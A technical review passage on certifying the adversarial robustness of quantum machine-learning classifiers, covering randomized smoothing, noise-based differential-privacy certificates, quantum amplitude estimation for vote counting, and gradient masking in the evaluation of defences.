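Montalbano and Banchi's hardware trial ran at 1,150 shots per second. At that rate, 100,000 shots take about 87 seconds per image, or about a day for 1,000 test images. Noisy copies may slow this down, since each one needs its own circuit settings. Returning a label without a certificate needs far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues found that, on ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

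### When a circuit needs no noise to be certified

The one-qubit classifier from the first section shows how much the choice of certificate matters. At x = 0.5, with θ = 0.3, the label flips when x rises by 0.771. Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies the cosine in the output by e^(−σ²/2), so the average output is

$$\tfrac12\left[1+e^{-\sigma^2/2}\cos(x+\theta)\right].$$

With σ = 0.25 this is 0.838, and the certified radius is 0.25. Stronger noise increases the radius to a maximum of 0.56 near σ = 0.95, after which it falls. Voting with unlimited copies certifies the full 0.771, but so does the fidelity condition of Weber and colleagues, described in the second section, which needs no noise.

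This generalises to any noise-free circuit that loads its data only once. If standard rotations encode each input and the clean probability is p, the fidelity condition protects a two-class label against every change shorter than arcsin(2p − 1), which is 0.30 at p = 0.65. Single-shot smoothing with the same average output matches this radius only if σ is about 0.8 radians. The gap is wider with amplitude encoding: for the earlier example image with 50 bright pixels, the fidelity condition certifies a pixel change of length 1.07, compared with 0.10 for single-shot smoothing at σ = 0.25.

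Smoothing is more useful where these limits don't hold, in circuits that reload their data with large trainable weights and in hybrids with a classical network in front. The reloading circuit that Wendlinger and colleagues trained without a penalty had a Lipschitz bound of 73.1. With that bound, a two-class readout of 0.3 (a probability of 0.65) is guaranteed only against input changes smaller than 0.004. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 would certify a radius of 0.10 if the average output stayed at 0.65 under the noise. The black-box theorem holds however large the weights are, but a steep circuit may give inconsistent answers on noisy copies of the input, which would make p low.

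### Where to add the noise

With amplitude encoding, the defender should add the noise to the pixels and normalise afterwards. Normalisation then counts as part of the black-box classifier, so the radius is in pixel units. The example image has a length of about 7.1, and noise with σ = 0.25 on 256 pixels has a typical length of 4. The noisy state therefore has a fidelity of about 50/(50 + 16) = 0.76 with the clean state.

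The same noise distorts a dim image more. Halving the brightness of every pixel leaves the clean encoded state unchanged, but it lowers the fidelity under the same noise to about 0.44. Because smoothing makes the amplitude-encoded state depend on brightness, a defender should fix the brightness scale before adding noise.

If the defender instead adds noise to the normalised amplitudes and rescales the result, the radius applies to the normalised vector. Multiplying it by the length of the unnormalised image vector gives approximately the radius in pixels. Noise with σ = 0.25 is too large here, because it is four times as long as the normalised image vector and leaves a fidelity of about 0.06. A σ of 0.25 per pixel is equivalent to about 0.035 per amplitude, so a reported σ or radius is hard to interpret without knowing which scale it uses.

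Each noisy copy of an amplitude-encoded image also needs its own deep preparation circuit, whereas angle encoding needs only new angles. Noise can push a value outside its normal range, but the theorem still holds because a rotation gate is defined for any angle.

### Training with noise

Training on clean images does not expose a circuit to inputs like the noisy copies. At a fidelity of 0.76, the fidelity condition guarantees that a copy keeps its label only if the circuit gives the clean image's label a probability above 0.93. In Lu and colleagues' circuits, this probability is typically 0.74 or less. Random noise usually does less harm than the worst case, but p may still not be high.

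Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on images with Gaussian noise of the same σ. Unlike adversarial training, this adds no circuits on a quantum processor, because a noisy image replaces the clean one in each update. Smoothing adds circuits only when the classifier is in use.

Too much noise removes information that the circuit needs. In an angle-encoded circuit that uses each input once, averaging over the noise scales an output term that depends on k inputs by e^(−kσ²/2). At σ = 0.25, a term that depends on ten inputs keeps 73% of its size, but one that depends on 100 keeps only 4%. Voting over many shots avoids this damping, though the noisy copies are still harder to classify.

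Smoothing can be combined with adversarial training. Salman and colleagues attacked the smoothed classifier during training and then certified it in the usual way. On CIFAR-10 photographs, this raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 43% to 58%. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network worked noticeably less well, because it prepares the network for altered images without added noise.

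For a neural network, every attack step then takes several evaluations on copies of the input with different noise. An angle-encoded quantum circuit could avoid these extra evaluations because it already needs many shots to estimate a gradient, and each shot can use a fresh noise sample. The parameter-shift rule then gives the gradient of the average output with no more shots than an attack on the unsmoothed circuit. This is also a derivation, and it applies only to the number of shots, since changing the settings between shots takes time.

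### A published certified accuracy

Saxena and colleagues provide the clearest published figure for a quantum classifier under Gaussian smoothing. Their model separates handwritten zeros from ones. A trainable linear layer reduces each image's 784 pixels to six numbers, and a simulated three-qubit circuit encodes each number twice. They trained the model on 200 images and tested it on 1,000.

They smoothed the six numbers rather than the pixels. They produced the Gaussian noise with a noise channel inside the circuit, which has the same average effect as adding fresh noise every time the circuit loads a number. With this method, loading a number L times divides the radius by √L. A defender can avoid that loss by adding noise once, before the circuit, so that all L uses share it. They converted the radius into pixels by dividing it by the largest factor by which the linear layer can stretch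 a change.

With σ between 0.25 and 0.5, almost 90% of the images were certifiably robust to changes of length 0.15, and accuracy stayed near 100%. Stronger noise left many images without a certificate, probably because it moved them closer to the decision boundary.

A length of 0.15 is small, since spreading it evenly over 784 pixels changes each by about 0.005, or little more than one of 256 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attacks of 0.1 per pixel in earlier sections have a length of 2.8. The true robustness is probably higher than the certified level, since PGD did much less damage than the certificates allow for. Some of this gap may arise because the conversion assumes that every attack exploits the linear layer's most sensitive direction.

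The researchers also tested points from two interleaved crescents, using each coordinate to set the angles of four qubits. One of their two radius formulas for this design appears to overstate the radius by a factor of two, because it treats the noise on the four qubits as shared, while the channels they describe act on each qubit independently.

Other certificates rely on noise that has no simple counterpart in the input. Weber and colleagues studied depolarising noise, and *Certified Robustness of Quantum Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples Through Quantum Noise* (Huang, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) uses random qubit rotations.

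### Counting the votes with a quantum computer

Most of the work in smoothing goes into estimating one probability. Estimating it to within an error e takes on the order of 1/e² classifications with ordinary sampling, but only on the order of 1/e with a quantum algorithm called amplitude estimation. This makes certification faster but doesn't make the classifier more robust, because the probability being estimated is the same.

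Wollschläger, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Randomized Smoothing Meets Quantum Computing*, worked this out for binary data, where noise flips bits instead of adding Gaussian numbers. Their algorithm has four parts:

1. Prepare one qubit per bit and rotate each so that measuring it would give the flipped value with the chosen probability. The register now holds all 2ⁿ noisy copies at once, each with an amplitude equal to the square root of its probability.
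2. Apply the classifier to the whole superposition in such a way that it reverses the sign of every copy with label 1.
3. Reflect the state about the starting superposition. If g is the probability of label 1 and g = sin²θ, steps 2 and 3 together rotate the state by 2θ.
4. Repeat the rotation a controlled number of times and read out its angle by phase estimation, a standard quantum routine. The angle gives g.

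With T uses of the classifier in one run, the error is at most

$$\frac{2\pi\sqrt{g(1-g)}}{T}+\frac{\pi^2}{T^2}$$

with a probability of at least 81%. Repeating the run and taking the median makes a failure unlikely. The following figures are calculated from this formula for g = 0.9 and a failure probability of about 0.1%, which takes 21 runs.

| Error | Classifications by sampling | Uses of the classifier by amplitude estimation | Uses in a single unbroken run |
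|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8,600 | 5,400 | 256 |
| 0.001 | 860,000 | 43,000 | 2,048 |
| 0.0001 | 86 million | 690,000 | 32,768 |

At an error of 0.01, the quantum method is hardly faster than sampling. The cruder formula in the paper gives 118 runs instead of 21, which would make the quantum method slower. Its advantage grows only when the defender needs a very precise estimate.

#### Discrete data

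Wollschläger and colleagues certified three classical models: an image network, a graph network and a language model. The image network had to recognise the digit 4 in black-and-white images of 16×16 pixels. The attacker could flip only pixels within a 17-pixel window, and the noise flipped each of these with probability 0.3. With seven counting qubits, which allow 128 uses of the classifier per run, the certificates for 50 images came close to the exact ones.

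The other tests used 170 graphs with six nodes, where the noise added connections, and 600 film reviews, where it removed neutral words. The algorithm certified most graphs against two added connections and some against six. It could not certify any graph against more than six, even when no number of added connections would change the exact smoothed classifier's prediction, because the algorithm's lower bound on g never reaches 1.

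The error fell about as fast as the theory predicts. When the quantum algorithm needed N uses of the classifier, sampling needed on the order of N^1.92 for the images and N^1.78 for the graphs, compared with an ideal of N². Although the number of uses grew faster for sampling, the quantum algorithm still had the higher error on the images over the range tested.

Everything ran on a simulator, and none of the three models ran as a quantum circuit. The researchers computed each model's answers to all possible noisy copies in advance and built an operation that reproduced them. For the image window, that is 2¹⁷ = 131,072 answers per image, which already give the exact probability. The experiment therefore checks the counting algorithm but does not reduce the computation needed.

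#### Time series

In *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis*, Franco, Kempkes and colleagues (2024) used a quantum classifier inside the algorithm. They turned half of each recording in the GunPoint motion data set into ten bits, which mark whether the signal in successive windows is high or low. A ten-qubit circuit with 50 layers classified these with 92% accuracy. A three-qubit circuit reached 100% on the Iris flower data.

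Their noise gives more weight to copies that differ from the input in one bit. Preparing the superposition by a standard method would have needed 2,045 gates at a depth of 2,036. They found an approximation with 43 gates and a depth of 6, but it needs ten extra qubits and puts some unwanted weight on copies that differ in more bits.

| Data | Noise | Shots, quantum version | Shots, ordinary smoothing | Qubits |
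|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | One bit | 8, 10, 12, 50 | 64, 100, 144, 2,500 | 9 |
| GunPoint | One bit | 20, 50, 120 | 50, 100, 500 | 22 |

On GunPoint, the quantum version certified more inputs at every radius with these settings. On Iris, it reached high certified accuracy with fewer than 50 shots, compared with 144 for ordinary smoothing. Both methods eventually reached 100% certified accuracy.

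The comparison counts shots, but taking fewer shots doesn't necessarily mean the certificate took less work, because one shot of the quantum version can use the classifier many times. For example, taking 50 shots at each of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 repetitions of the rotation would use the classifier 50 × 63 = 3,150 times, compared with 2,500 times for ordinary smoothing.

The problems are also small enough to solve without smoothing. Classifying all ten neighbours of a ten-bit input shows whether flipping any single bit changes its label. Smoothing becomes worthwhile when there are too many combinations to check, such as the about 2.8 million ways to flip up to three bits out of 256.

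When the classifier is itself quantum and the algorithm uses the classifier's readout directly, it estimates the average output, as single-shot smoothing does, so a circuit with small margins gets small certified radii. Certifying the majority vote would require the algorithm to determine the label of every noisy copy within the superposition, which would make the circuit even deeper.

#### Gaussian noise and circuit depth

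Neither paper covers Gaussian noise on continuous inputs. A register of qubits holds only finitely many values, so the algorithm has to replace the Gaussian with a grid. Wollschläger and colleagues point out that an earlier proposal by Sahdev and Kumar used such a grid, but its lower bound applied only to the grid version. A valid certificate would also have to account for the difference between the grid and the true Gaussian.

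Circuit depth is the larger obstacle. Ordinary smoothing runs one short circuit many times, so an error spoils only one shot, whereas amplitude estimation has to keep a single state intact through hundreds of uses of the classifier. If the classifier has 40 CNOT gates and runs forwards and backwards at each use, the 256 uses in the first row of the earlier table take about 20,000 CNOT gates. At the average two-qubit error of 0.72% on Ren and colleagues' chip, there would be almost 150 errors per run, and even at one error in 10,000 gates there would be about two. Franco and colleagues suggest error mitigation and better circuit layouts, but they ran their tests only on a simulator, which took about 21 minutes per input.

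## Circuit noise as a substitute for smoothing

Hardware noise spoils long computations such as amplitude estimation, but it might also replace the Gaussian noise that smoothing adds deliberately. Du, Hsieh and colleagues (2020) argued in *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries* that depolarising noise scrambles an attacker's changes, and they derived a certified distance that grows with the noise. Their certificate is valid for a two-class circuit with the noise they assume, but the same circuit has a larger certified distance without the noise.

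### A certificate from differential privacy

Du and colleagues assume global depolarising noise, which replaces the state of the whole register by a completely random one with probability p. No gate can change the completely random state, so it doesn't matter where in the circuit the noise acts. Noise of strengths p₁, p₂ and so on combines into a single strength p, with 1 − p = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)⋯. If each of the K classes covers an equal share of the measurement outcomes, the noise changes a class probability y to

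$$\tilde y=(1-p)\,y+\frac pK .$$

The certificate uses differential privacy, a concept that computer scientists developed to protect personal records. A procedure is ε-differentially private if exchanging its input for a neighbouring one changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. Neighbouring databases differ in one person's record. Neighbouring quantum states lie within a trace distance τ of each other. The argument has four steps:

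1. The noisy probabilities of a class for two neighbouring states differ by at most (1 − p)τ.
2. No noisy class probability is below p/K.
3. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore at most 1 + K(1 − p)τ/p, which is e^ε.
4. At worst, an attack divides the probability of the top class by e^ε and multiplies that of the runner-up by e^ε. The label is safe if the top class leads by a factor B greater than e^(2ε).

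Solving for τ gives the certified distance

$$\tau=\frac{p}{K(1-p)}\left(\sqrt B-1\right).$$

In the paper's simulation, a two-qubit circuit distinguished two species of iris. For one flower, the correct class had a probability of 0.589 without noise and 0.545 at p = 0.5, where B was 1.20. For τ = 0.02, e^(2ε) is 1.08, which is less than B, so the certificate holds. (The paper lists 1.04 as ε, but that is the value of e^ε.) At p = 0.1, B rises to 1.38 but e^(2ε) rises to 1.85, so the formula can't certify the same distance. The paper's attack at this setting still did not change the label.

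### The same protection without noise

Du and colleagues also prove that their noise never changes which class is most probable, which they present as evidence that noise does not harm accuracy. The result also holds for altered inputs, so with unlimited shots the noisy circuit has the same adversarial examples as the noise-free one. This is also true in Zhang and colleagues' noise model.

The next table applies their formula to a two-class input whose correct class has a clean probability of 0.9. The comparison is calculated from the published formulas and is not itself a published result.

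| Noise p | Noisy probability of the correct class | Lead B | Certified trace distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.896 | 8.6 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 6.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 2.3 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 1.17 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.504 | 1.02 | 0.398 |

The certified distance approaches 0.4 as p approaches 1. The noise-free slope bound already gives 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and it also applies to the noisy circuit because both circuits assign the same labels. For the example flower, the slope bound certifies 0.089, while the privacy formula certifies 0.047 at p = 0.5 and 0.010 at p = 0.1.

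The certificate grows with noise because the proof relies on differential privacy, which compares probabilities by their ratio. Without noise, the wrong class can have a probability close to zero, and a tiny change to the input can multiply it a thousandfold without coming close to changing the label. Noise raises the smallest possible probability, which limits this ratio.

For two classes, the privacy argument can never beat the slope bound. Suppose some kind of noise keeps every class probability at or above f and shrinks all trace distances by at least a factor c. The argument then certifies (√B − 1)f/c. Since f cannot exceed the noisy probability of the wrong class, 1 − ỹ,

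$$\frac{(\sqrt B-1)f}{c}\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{\tilde y(1-\tilde y)}-(1-\tilde y)}{c}\;\le\;\frac{\tilde y-\frac12}{c}.$$

The right-hand side is the slope bound for the noisy circuit. For global depolarising noise, c is 1 − p, and the expression reduces to y − ½.

A builder therefore does not need a noise model if the circuit loads its data only once and its noise does not depend on the input, because the slope bound then applies directly to the probability measured on the noisy device. For example, a lower confidence limit of 0.70 on that probability certifies a distance of 0.20.

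Du and colleagues see a quantum advantage in their formula because it contains no details of the classifier. The classical method they compare it with adds random noise inside a neural network, and its certificate depends on how steeply the network's output can change, which is often too hard to compute. The quantum formula needs no such term because the output of a quantum circuit can never change faster than its input state, even without noise. However, converting the trace distance into pixels does require details of the classifier, because the conversion depends on the encoding.

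### The best possible certificate

Weber and colleagues derive their fidelity condition by treating the classifier as a test that distinguishes the clean state from an altered one. The classifier's original label A counts as "clean", and any other label counts as "altered". If the classifier outputs A with probability p_A on the clean state, the false-alarm rate is 1 − p_A. The rate of missed alterations is the probability that it outputs A on the altered state.

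Let β* be the lowest miss rate that any test can achieve with that false-alarm rate. The classifier can't do better than the best test, so it gives the altered state label A with a probability of at least β*. If β* exceeds one half, the label is safe. With several classes, the corresponding condition is

$$\beta^*_{1-p_A}+\beta^*_{p_B}>1,$$

where p_B is an upper limit on the runner-up's probability and each subscript is the allowed false-alarm rate.

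In general, finding β* requires solving a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation over matrices that standard software can handle for small systems. For two pure states and two classes, the condition reduces to the fidelity limit ½ + √(p_A(1 − p_A)) from the second section.

This condition is tight for two classes, meaning that for any altered state that fails it, some classifier with the same clean probability gives that state a different label. Global depolarising noise does not change that classifier's labels, so no certificate based only on the clean probability and the noise strength can guarantee robustness beyond the noise-free condition. For a pure state with a clean probability of 0.9, that limit is a trace distance of 0.447, compared with at most 0.4 from the privacy formula.

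The condition also covers natural noise, but it is as strict as if an attacker had chosen that noise. Global depolarising noise of strength p lowers the fidelity of a large register to about 1 − p, so at a clean probability of 0.9 the condition guarantees the label only up to p = 0.2, although the label actually survives at any p below 1.

### What the noise costs in shots

Noise shrinks the margin, so resolving it takes more shots. If z is the noise-free readout, between −1 and 1, the noisy readout is (1 − p)z. The number of shots needed to keep the noisy readout three standard errors from zero grows roughly as 1/(1 − p)².

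| Noise p | Shots at a clean probability of 0.90 | Shots at a clean probability of 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 270 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 330 |
| 0.5 | 47 | 1,100 |
| 0.9 | 1,400 | 28,000 |
| 0.99 | 141,000 | 2.8 million |

High values of p are realistic for deep circuits. An eight-qubit circuit with 40 layers and one CNOT gate per qubit in each layer has 320 CNOT gates. At the average two-qubit error of 0.72% on Ren and colleagues' chip, about 10% of runs would have no two-qubit errors. If each error randomised the whole register, p would be about 0.9.

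Du and colleagues give the same dependence on 1 − p, but their constant is too small by a factor of 16. For a clean probability of 0.9, no noise and 95% certainty, their formula gives a requirement of less than one shot. Their worked example with finite shots sets the error margin of a probability to 0.95, which looks like a confidence level entered in the wrong place. Recalculating the example with 95% confidence still supports their conclusion that 5,000 shots certify the flower at τ = 0.02. The margin is then 0.019, and the lead is at least 1.14, above the required 1.08. With 500 shots, the estimate is too imprecise to establish which class leads.

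Shot noise probably explains their main experimental result too. They attacked the iris classifier with 50 gradient steps and used 300 shots to estimate each probability. When the attack could change the input by a length of 0.4, accuracy fell to zero without circuit noise but stayed above zero at p = 0.5 and p = 0.8. When the attack could change the input by a length of 0.5, only the circuit with p = 0.8 still classified any flowers correctly.

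The paper's own ranking result implies that these differences would disappear with unlimited shots on the same altered inputs. Suppose an attack has lowered the probability of the correct class to 0.3. Without noise, 300 shots almost never return the correct label. With noise at p = 0.8, the probability rises to 0.46, and sampling error produces the correct label about 8% of the time. The same randomness harms clean inputs, and the flower with a clean probability of 0.589 would get the wrong label in about 27% of attempts. The noise may also have disturbed the attack's gradient estimates, which would weaken the attack without removing any adversarial examples.

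### Noise that can change a label

The ranking argument requires noise that affects all classes equally. Some readouts break this condition even under global depolarising noise. Du and colleagues discuss a quantum kernel classifier that assigns class 0 if the probability of measuring 0 on every qubit exceeds one half. A completely random eight-qubit state gives that outcome with probability 1/256, so noise of p = 0.5 lowers a probability of 0.6 to 0.302 and changes the label. The noise thus biases the classifier towards class 1, which protects inputs of that class but makes class 0 inputs easier to misclassify.

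Relaxation has a similar effect on an ordinary one-qubit readout. If the qubit falls from 1 to 0 with probability 0.1 just before measurement, the classifier predicts class 1 only when that class's probability without relaxation is above 0.556. This makes it harder for an attacker to change a prediction from 0 to 1 and easier to change one from 1 to 0. A defender can undo this bias by moving the decision threshold.

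Noise on separate qubits can change labels less predictably. If depolarising noise of strength p hits each qubit before the last entangling gates, any part of the readout that depends on k qubits jointly is multiplied by (1 − p)^k. For example, a one-qubit term of 0.3 and a three-qubit term of −0.5 give a readout of −0.2. At p = 0.3, the terms become 0.21 and −0.17, so the readout becomes positive and the label flips. Like Gaussian smoothing, this noise changes the function the circuit computes, but it suppresses useful joint terms as readily as those an attacker exploits.

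Noise during training can also change the angles the optimiser finds. With the loss −log ỹ, the slope with respect to the clean probability y has size (1 − p)/ỹ. In a two-class problem, an input at y = 0.1 has nine times the influence of one at y = 0.9 without noise, but only 2.3 times at p = 0.5. Noise therefore reduces the relative weight of badly misclassified inputs in training, and only an attack on the trained circuit can show whether this makes the circuit more robust.

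### Random rotations

Huang and colleagues apply a random rotation about the X axis to every input qubit, with the tangent of each angle between two limits. Using the same privacy argument, they certify a trace distance of

$$\tau=(\sqrt B-1)\,t^{\,n}$$

for n qubits and a minimum noise level t. The factor tⁿ is their lower limit on every class probability, and it makes the certificate shrink exponentially with the number of qubits. With eight qubits, t = 0.5 and a noisy probability of 0.9 for the correct class, the formula gives 0.008. The slope bound for the same output gives 0.4.

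The lower limit does not hold for every input. Rotation about the X axis leaves the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 unchanged, apart from an undetectable phase. If every qubit is in that state, the noise does nothing, and the circuit can still give one class a probability of zero. The rotation circuit drawn in the paper prepares a qubit in this state before rotating it.

Huang and colleagues also show that noise does not change a label if its clean probability exceeds (1 + h)ⁿ/2, where h is a lower limit on the tangents. For eight qubits and h = 0.1, this threshold is 1.07, which no probability can reach. Stronger noise is supposed to enlarge the certificate, but it also leaves fewer inputs that are guaranteed to keep their label.

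Their experiment does not test the defence, because they set t to zero, which makes the certified distance zero, and they report no attack. On three-qubit inputs, accuracy was similar with and without noise for three upper limits on the noise's size (about 0.39, 0.025 and 0.0001).

Random rotations can still provide a useful certificate if they match the encoding. When an angle-encoded circuit loads x by a rotation, a further rotation by δ about the same axis gives the same state as loading x + δ. Rotating by Gaussian angles drawn afresh for each run is therefore equivalent to Gaussian smoothing of the input, and the certificate from the previous section applies.

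### Attacks on simulated noisy circuits

In *Quantum Neural Networks Under Depolarization Noise*, Winderl, Franco and Lorenz (2023) tested the defence on larger problems. They trained amplitude-encoded circuits on seven data sets, added depolarising noise and attacked the classical inputs, mostly with FGSM. The digit circuits had eight qubits and 40 layers. The simulator computed exact probabilities, so shot noise cannot account for any loss of accuracy.

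| Data set (classes) | Clean accuracy without noise | Mean certified distance at p = 0.1 | At p = 0.5 | Effect of noise under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (2) | 100% | 0.042 | 0.060 | Gain for large changes only |
| Breast cancer (2) | 91.2% | 0.062 | 0.052 | Gain for large changes only |
| Diabetes (2) | 67.1% | 0.004 | 0.004 | Some gain, even for small changes |
| MNIST digits (2) | 99.6% | 0.024 | 0.0015 | No significant gain |
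| MNIST digits (4) | 90.4% | 0.010 | 0.0004 | No gain |
| MNIST digits (10) | 80.0% | 0.002 | −0.0001 | No gain |
| CIFAR photographs (2) | 82.5% | 0.002 | 0.00005 | No significant gain |

The gains on the first three data sets typically appeared when accuracy was already close to or below 50%, where a two-class classifier has no practical use. On the photographs, noise of p = 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 82.5% to 79%. Under an attack of size 0.03, the same noise raised accuracy from 56% to 58%, or four images in a test set of 200. At p = 0.5, accuracy was 49% with or without the attack.

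Global depolarising noise could not have caused this collapse, since it leaves every label unchanged when probabilities are exact. Winderl and colleagues define their noise for single qubits, which can reduce accuracy if it acts before the final gates. Their definition also makes p the probability of an error, so p = 0.75 already randomises a qubit completely. At p = 0.9, the qubit's signal has one fifth of its original strength and the opposite sign. The experiment is therefore consistent with the theorem of Du and colleagues, but it is evidence against relying on ordinary device noise to protect a classifier.

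The certified distances in the table are not reliable guarantees either, because they come from the formula for global noise. If depolarising noise of 0.1 (in Du and colleagues' convention) acts on each of three qubits before the circuit, the probability of a class can be as low as 0.007, but the formula assumes it is at least 0.05. One entry is negative because the average counts misclassified inputs as negative distances.

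Winderl and colleagues also argue that a certified distance covers attacks with the same limit on each input value, because the largest single change never exceeds the total length of the change. But changes that each stay within that limit can combine to a total length greater than the certified distance. With 256 amplitudes, even a valid distance of 0.024 would cover all such attacks only up to a limit of 0.0015 per amplitude.

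They then combined noise with adversarial training, using three PGD steps with limits of 0.01 to 0.09. Adversarial training alone brought no significant gain on the digits, in contrast to Lu and colleagues' result, and adding noise did not help. The paper's abstract refers to a multi-class classifier, but the researchers attacked the combination only on the two-digit task. For four and ten digits, they report certified distances for the combination, which fell as noise increased. They ended training once the loss reached a preset value, which can leave thin margins and may have contributed to the weak result of adversarial training.

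### Noise designed for the classifier

Specially designed noise might help even if natural noise does not. *Constructing Optimal Noise Channels for Enhanced Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* (Winderl, Franco and Lorenz, 2024) defines a family of noise channels by two numbers, α and γ. α limits the fraction of the trace distance between two states that remains after the channel, and γ is the lowest probability that any class can have. The privacy argument then certifies a distance of (√B − 1)γ/α. Setting α = 1 − p and γ = p/2 gives the formula for depolarising noise. The certificate for random rotations has the same form, but the paper's derivation of it requires both classes to have a probability of at least one half. By the inequality above, none of these certificates can exceed the slope bound for the same noisy two-class circuit.

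The formula also gives an infinite certified distance at α = 0, where the classifier's output is random and does not depend on its input. Winderl and colleagues therefore counted an input as certifiable only if its two class probabilities differed by at least 0.05, or 0.01 for the diabetes data.

A semidefinite program was used to find the channel that gives the correct classes the highest total probability. In simulated FGSM attacks, circuits with this channel kept higher accuracy than circuits with depolarising noise. But the channel was deliberately fitted to the test inputs and their true labels to make it optimal for the attacked samples. It is therefore a benchmark for how well a channel could do rather than a defence that could be used on new data.

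It is also doubtful that noise produced the improvement. To enforce α, the program requires a fixed share of the channel to be complete depolarising noise, while the rest can be any quantum operation that respects γ. By the ranking argument, the depolarising share changes no labels in a two-class circuit with a balanced readout, so any gain in accuracy must come from the other operation, which works like an extra trained layer. This would also explain why the optimal channels for different noise strengths gave nearly overlapping accuracy curves.

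The method is currently limited to very small circuits. Winderl and colleagues could solve the program for up to three qubits, where the matrix describing the channel has 4,096 entries. The matrix would have about 4.3 billion entries for the eight qubits of a 256-pixel image.

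## How to check that a robustness gain is real

A defended circuit can score well under attack because the attack was weak. This has often misled neural network researchers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven relied on making gradients unusable to an attacker, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The problem persisted in 2024, when *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* retested a newer defence, found that it was not highly robust, and attributed such failures to the way researchers evaluate defences.

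Gradient masking makes gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Quantum circuits can do this without anyone intending it.

### How circuits hide their gradients

Shot noise is one cause of false robustness gains. Suppose a circuit with 256 angle-encoded inputs gives the correct class a probability of 0.54, and the slope of that probability with respect to each input is 0.002 in magnitude. An FGSM step of 0.1 with all the signs right lowers the probability by about 256 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.051, which flips the label. But with 1,000 shots per circuit, each measured slope has a standard error of 0.011, so the attacker gets only about 57% of the signs right. The step then lowers the probability by about 0.007, and the label doesn't change. With 100,000 shots, the attacker gets 96% of the signs right and the attack succeeds.

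Barren plateaus, regions where gradients shrink exponentially with the number of qubits, make the problem worse. They are best known for hindering training, but they can also hide input gradients. They appear when a circuit scrambles its input so thoroughly that the result resembles a random state. For n qubits, a single-qubit readout of such a state typically differs from zero by about 1/√2ⁿ, which is 0.03 for ten qubits and 0.001 for twenty, and its gradients shrink at the same rate.

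A small gradient does not by itself show that a classifier is robust, because the distance to the decision boundary is roughly the readout divided by its slope. A readout of 0.4 with a slope of 0.8 reaches zero after an input change of about 0.5. If scrambling shrinks both a hundredfold, the distance is still about 0.5, but measuring the slope with the same relative precision takes 10,000 times as many shots. A small slope indicates robustness only if the readout is large and the slope stays small throughout the region the attacker can reach.

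A white-box attacker can avoid shot noise by simulating the circuit, which gives exact gradients however small they are. Storing the state takes about 17 megabytes for twenty qubits and about 17 gigabytes for thirty, and soon after that exact simulation becomes impractical. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes of unusable gradients, each with its own remedy. The table applies their scheme to quantum classifiers.

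| Cause | Where it occurs in a quantum classifier | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| A step with no useful slope | Rounding before the encoding; returning only a majority label | Runs the step normally, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
| Randomness | Shot noise, smoothing noise, random gates | Averages the gradient over many samples, or simulates the average |
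| Vanishing slopes | Barren plateaus, a saturated softmax | Simulates exactly, attacks the readouts instead of the loss, or attacks a smoother copy |

A smoother copy of the target classifier can be a shallow circuit or a classical Fourier network trained to imitate the target's outputs. The copy's gradients only approximate the target's, but that is enough for a transfer attack.

### Randomised encodings, the hardest case

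*Enhancing quantum adversarial robustness by randomized encodings* (Gong, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that deliberately creates barren plateaus for the attacker. A sender applies a secret random operation E to the data state, and the receiver undoes it before classification. Without an attack, the two operations cancel, so clean accuracy doesn't change. An attacker who tampers with the state in transit knows the classifier but not E.

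The encoders form a unitary 2-design, a set of operations whose averages match those of completely random operations up to second order. The attacker adds a circuit of adjustable gates, which starts out doing nothing, and follows the gradient of the loss. Gong and colleagues prove that each slope averages zero over the encoders, with a variance of at most

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Tr}(A^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(\rho H^2)}{d^2-1},$$

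where d = 2ⁿ, A is the generator of the attacker's gate, ρ is the input state and H is the measured quantity, carried back through the classifier.

For an ordinary rotation gate, Tr(A²) is d/4, so the typical slope can be as large as 1/√(2d), which is 0.022 for ten qubits and 0.0007 for twenty. The slopes therefore shrink at the same rate as the perturbation needed to fool a classifier on random states, which shrinks as 1/√d. The conclusion that the slopes shrink faster, as 1/d, does not account for the growth of Tr(A²) with d. If E stays fixed and the attacker sees the classifier's answers, the standard error equals the typical slope at about d shots per circuit, or roughly 1,000 shots for ten qubits and a million for twenty.

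A less demanding version scrambles separate blocks of qubits. Its proof assumes that each of the attacker's gates acts on every block at once, so it doesn't cover a rotation of a single qubit. If the classifier reads out that qubit's block directly, the slope for such a rotation need not shrink as the system grows.

#### What the secret protects

Secrecy can still protect the classifier if the sender draws a new encoder for every shot. The averaging formula in the proof then implies that any fixed tampering operation acts like global depolarising noise. Such noise can obscure the readout, but it cannot bias a balanced two-class classifier towards the wrong label. This conclusion is derived here from the formula and is not one of the published theorems.

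The defence works as encryption, so its protection disappears once the attacker learns E. If an operation V fools the undefended classifier, EVE† fools the defended one, because the receiver's decoding turns it back into V. The fidelity between the clean and altered states is the same in both cases, so every adversarial example still works with a perturbation of the same size.

This makes secrecy a fair assumption on a quantum communication link where the two parties share fresh keys, as Gong and colleagues propose. It is less convincing in a cloud service. *Critical Evaluation of Quantum Machine Learning for Adversarial Robustness* (Nowmi, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers inside such services who can see compiled circuits, which would include the encoder. Reusing an encoder is also risky because an attacker might learn it from samples. Gong and colleagues point out that learning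 a general unitary takes exponentially many samples, but the four-layer encoders in their simulations have only 160 angles at ten qubits, and such a short circuit may be much easier to learn.

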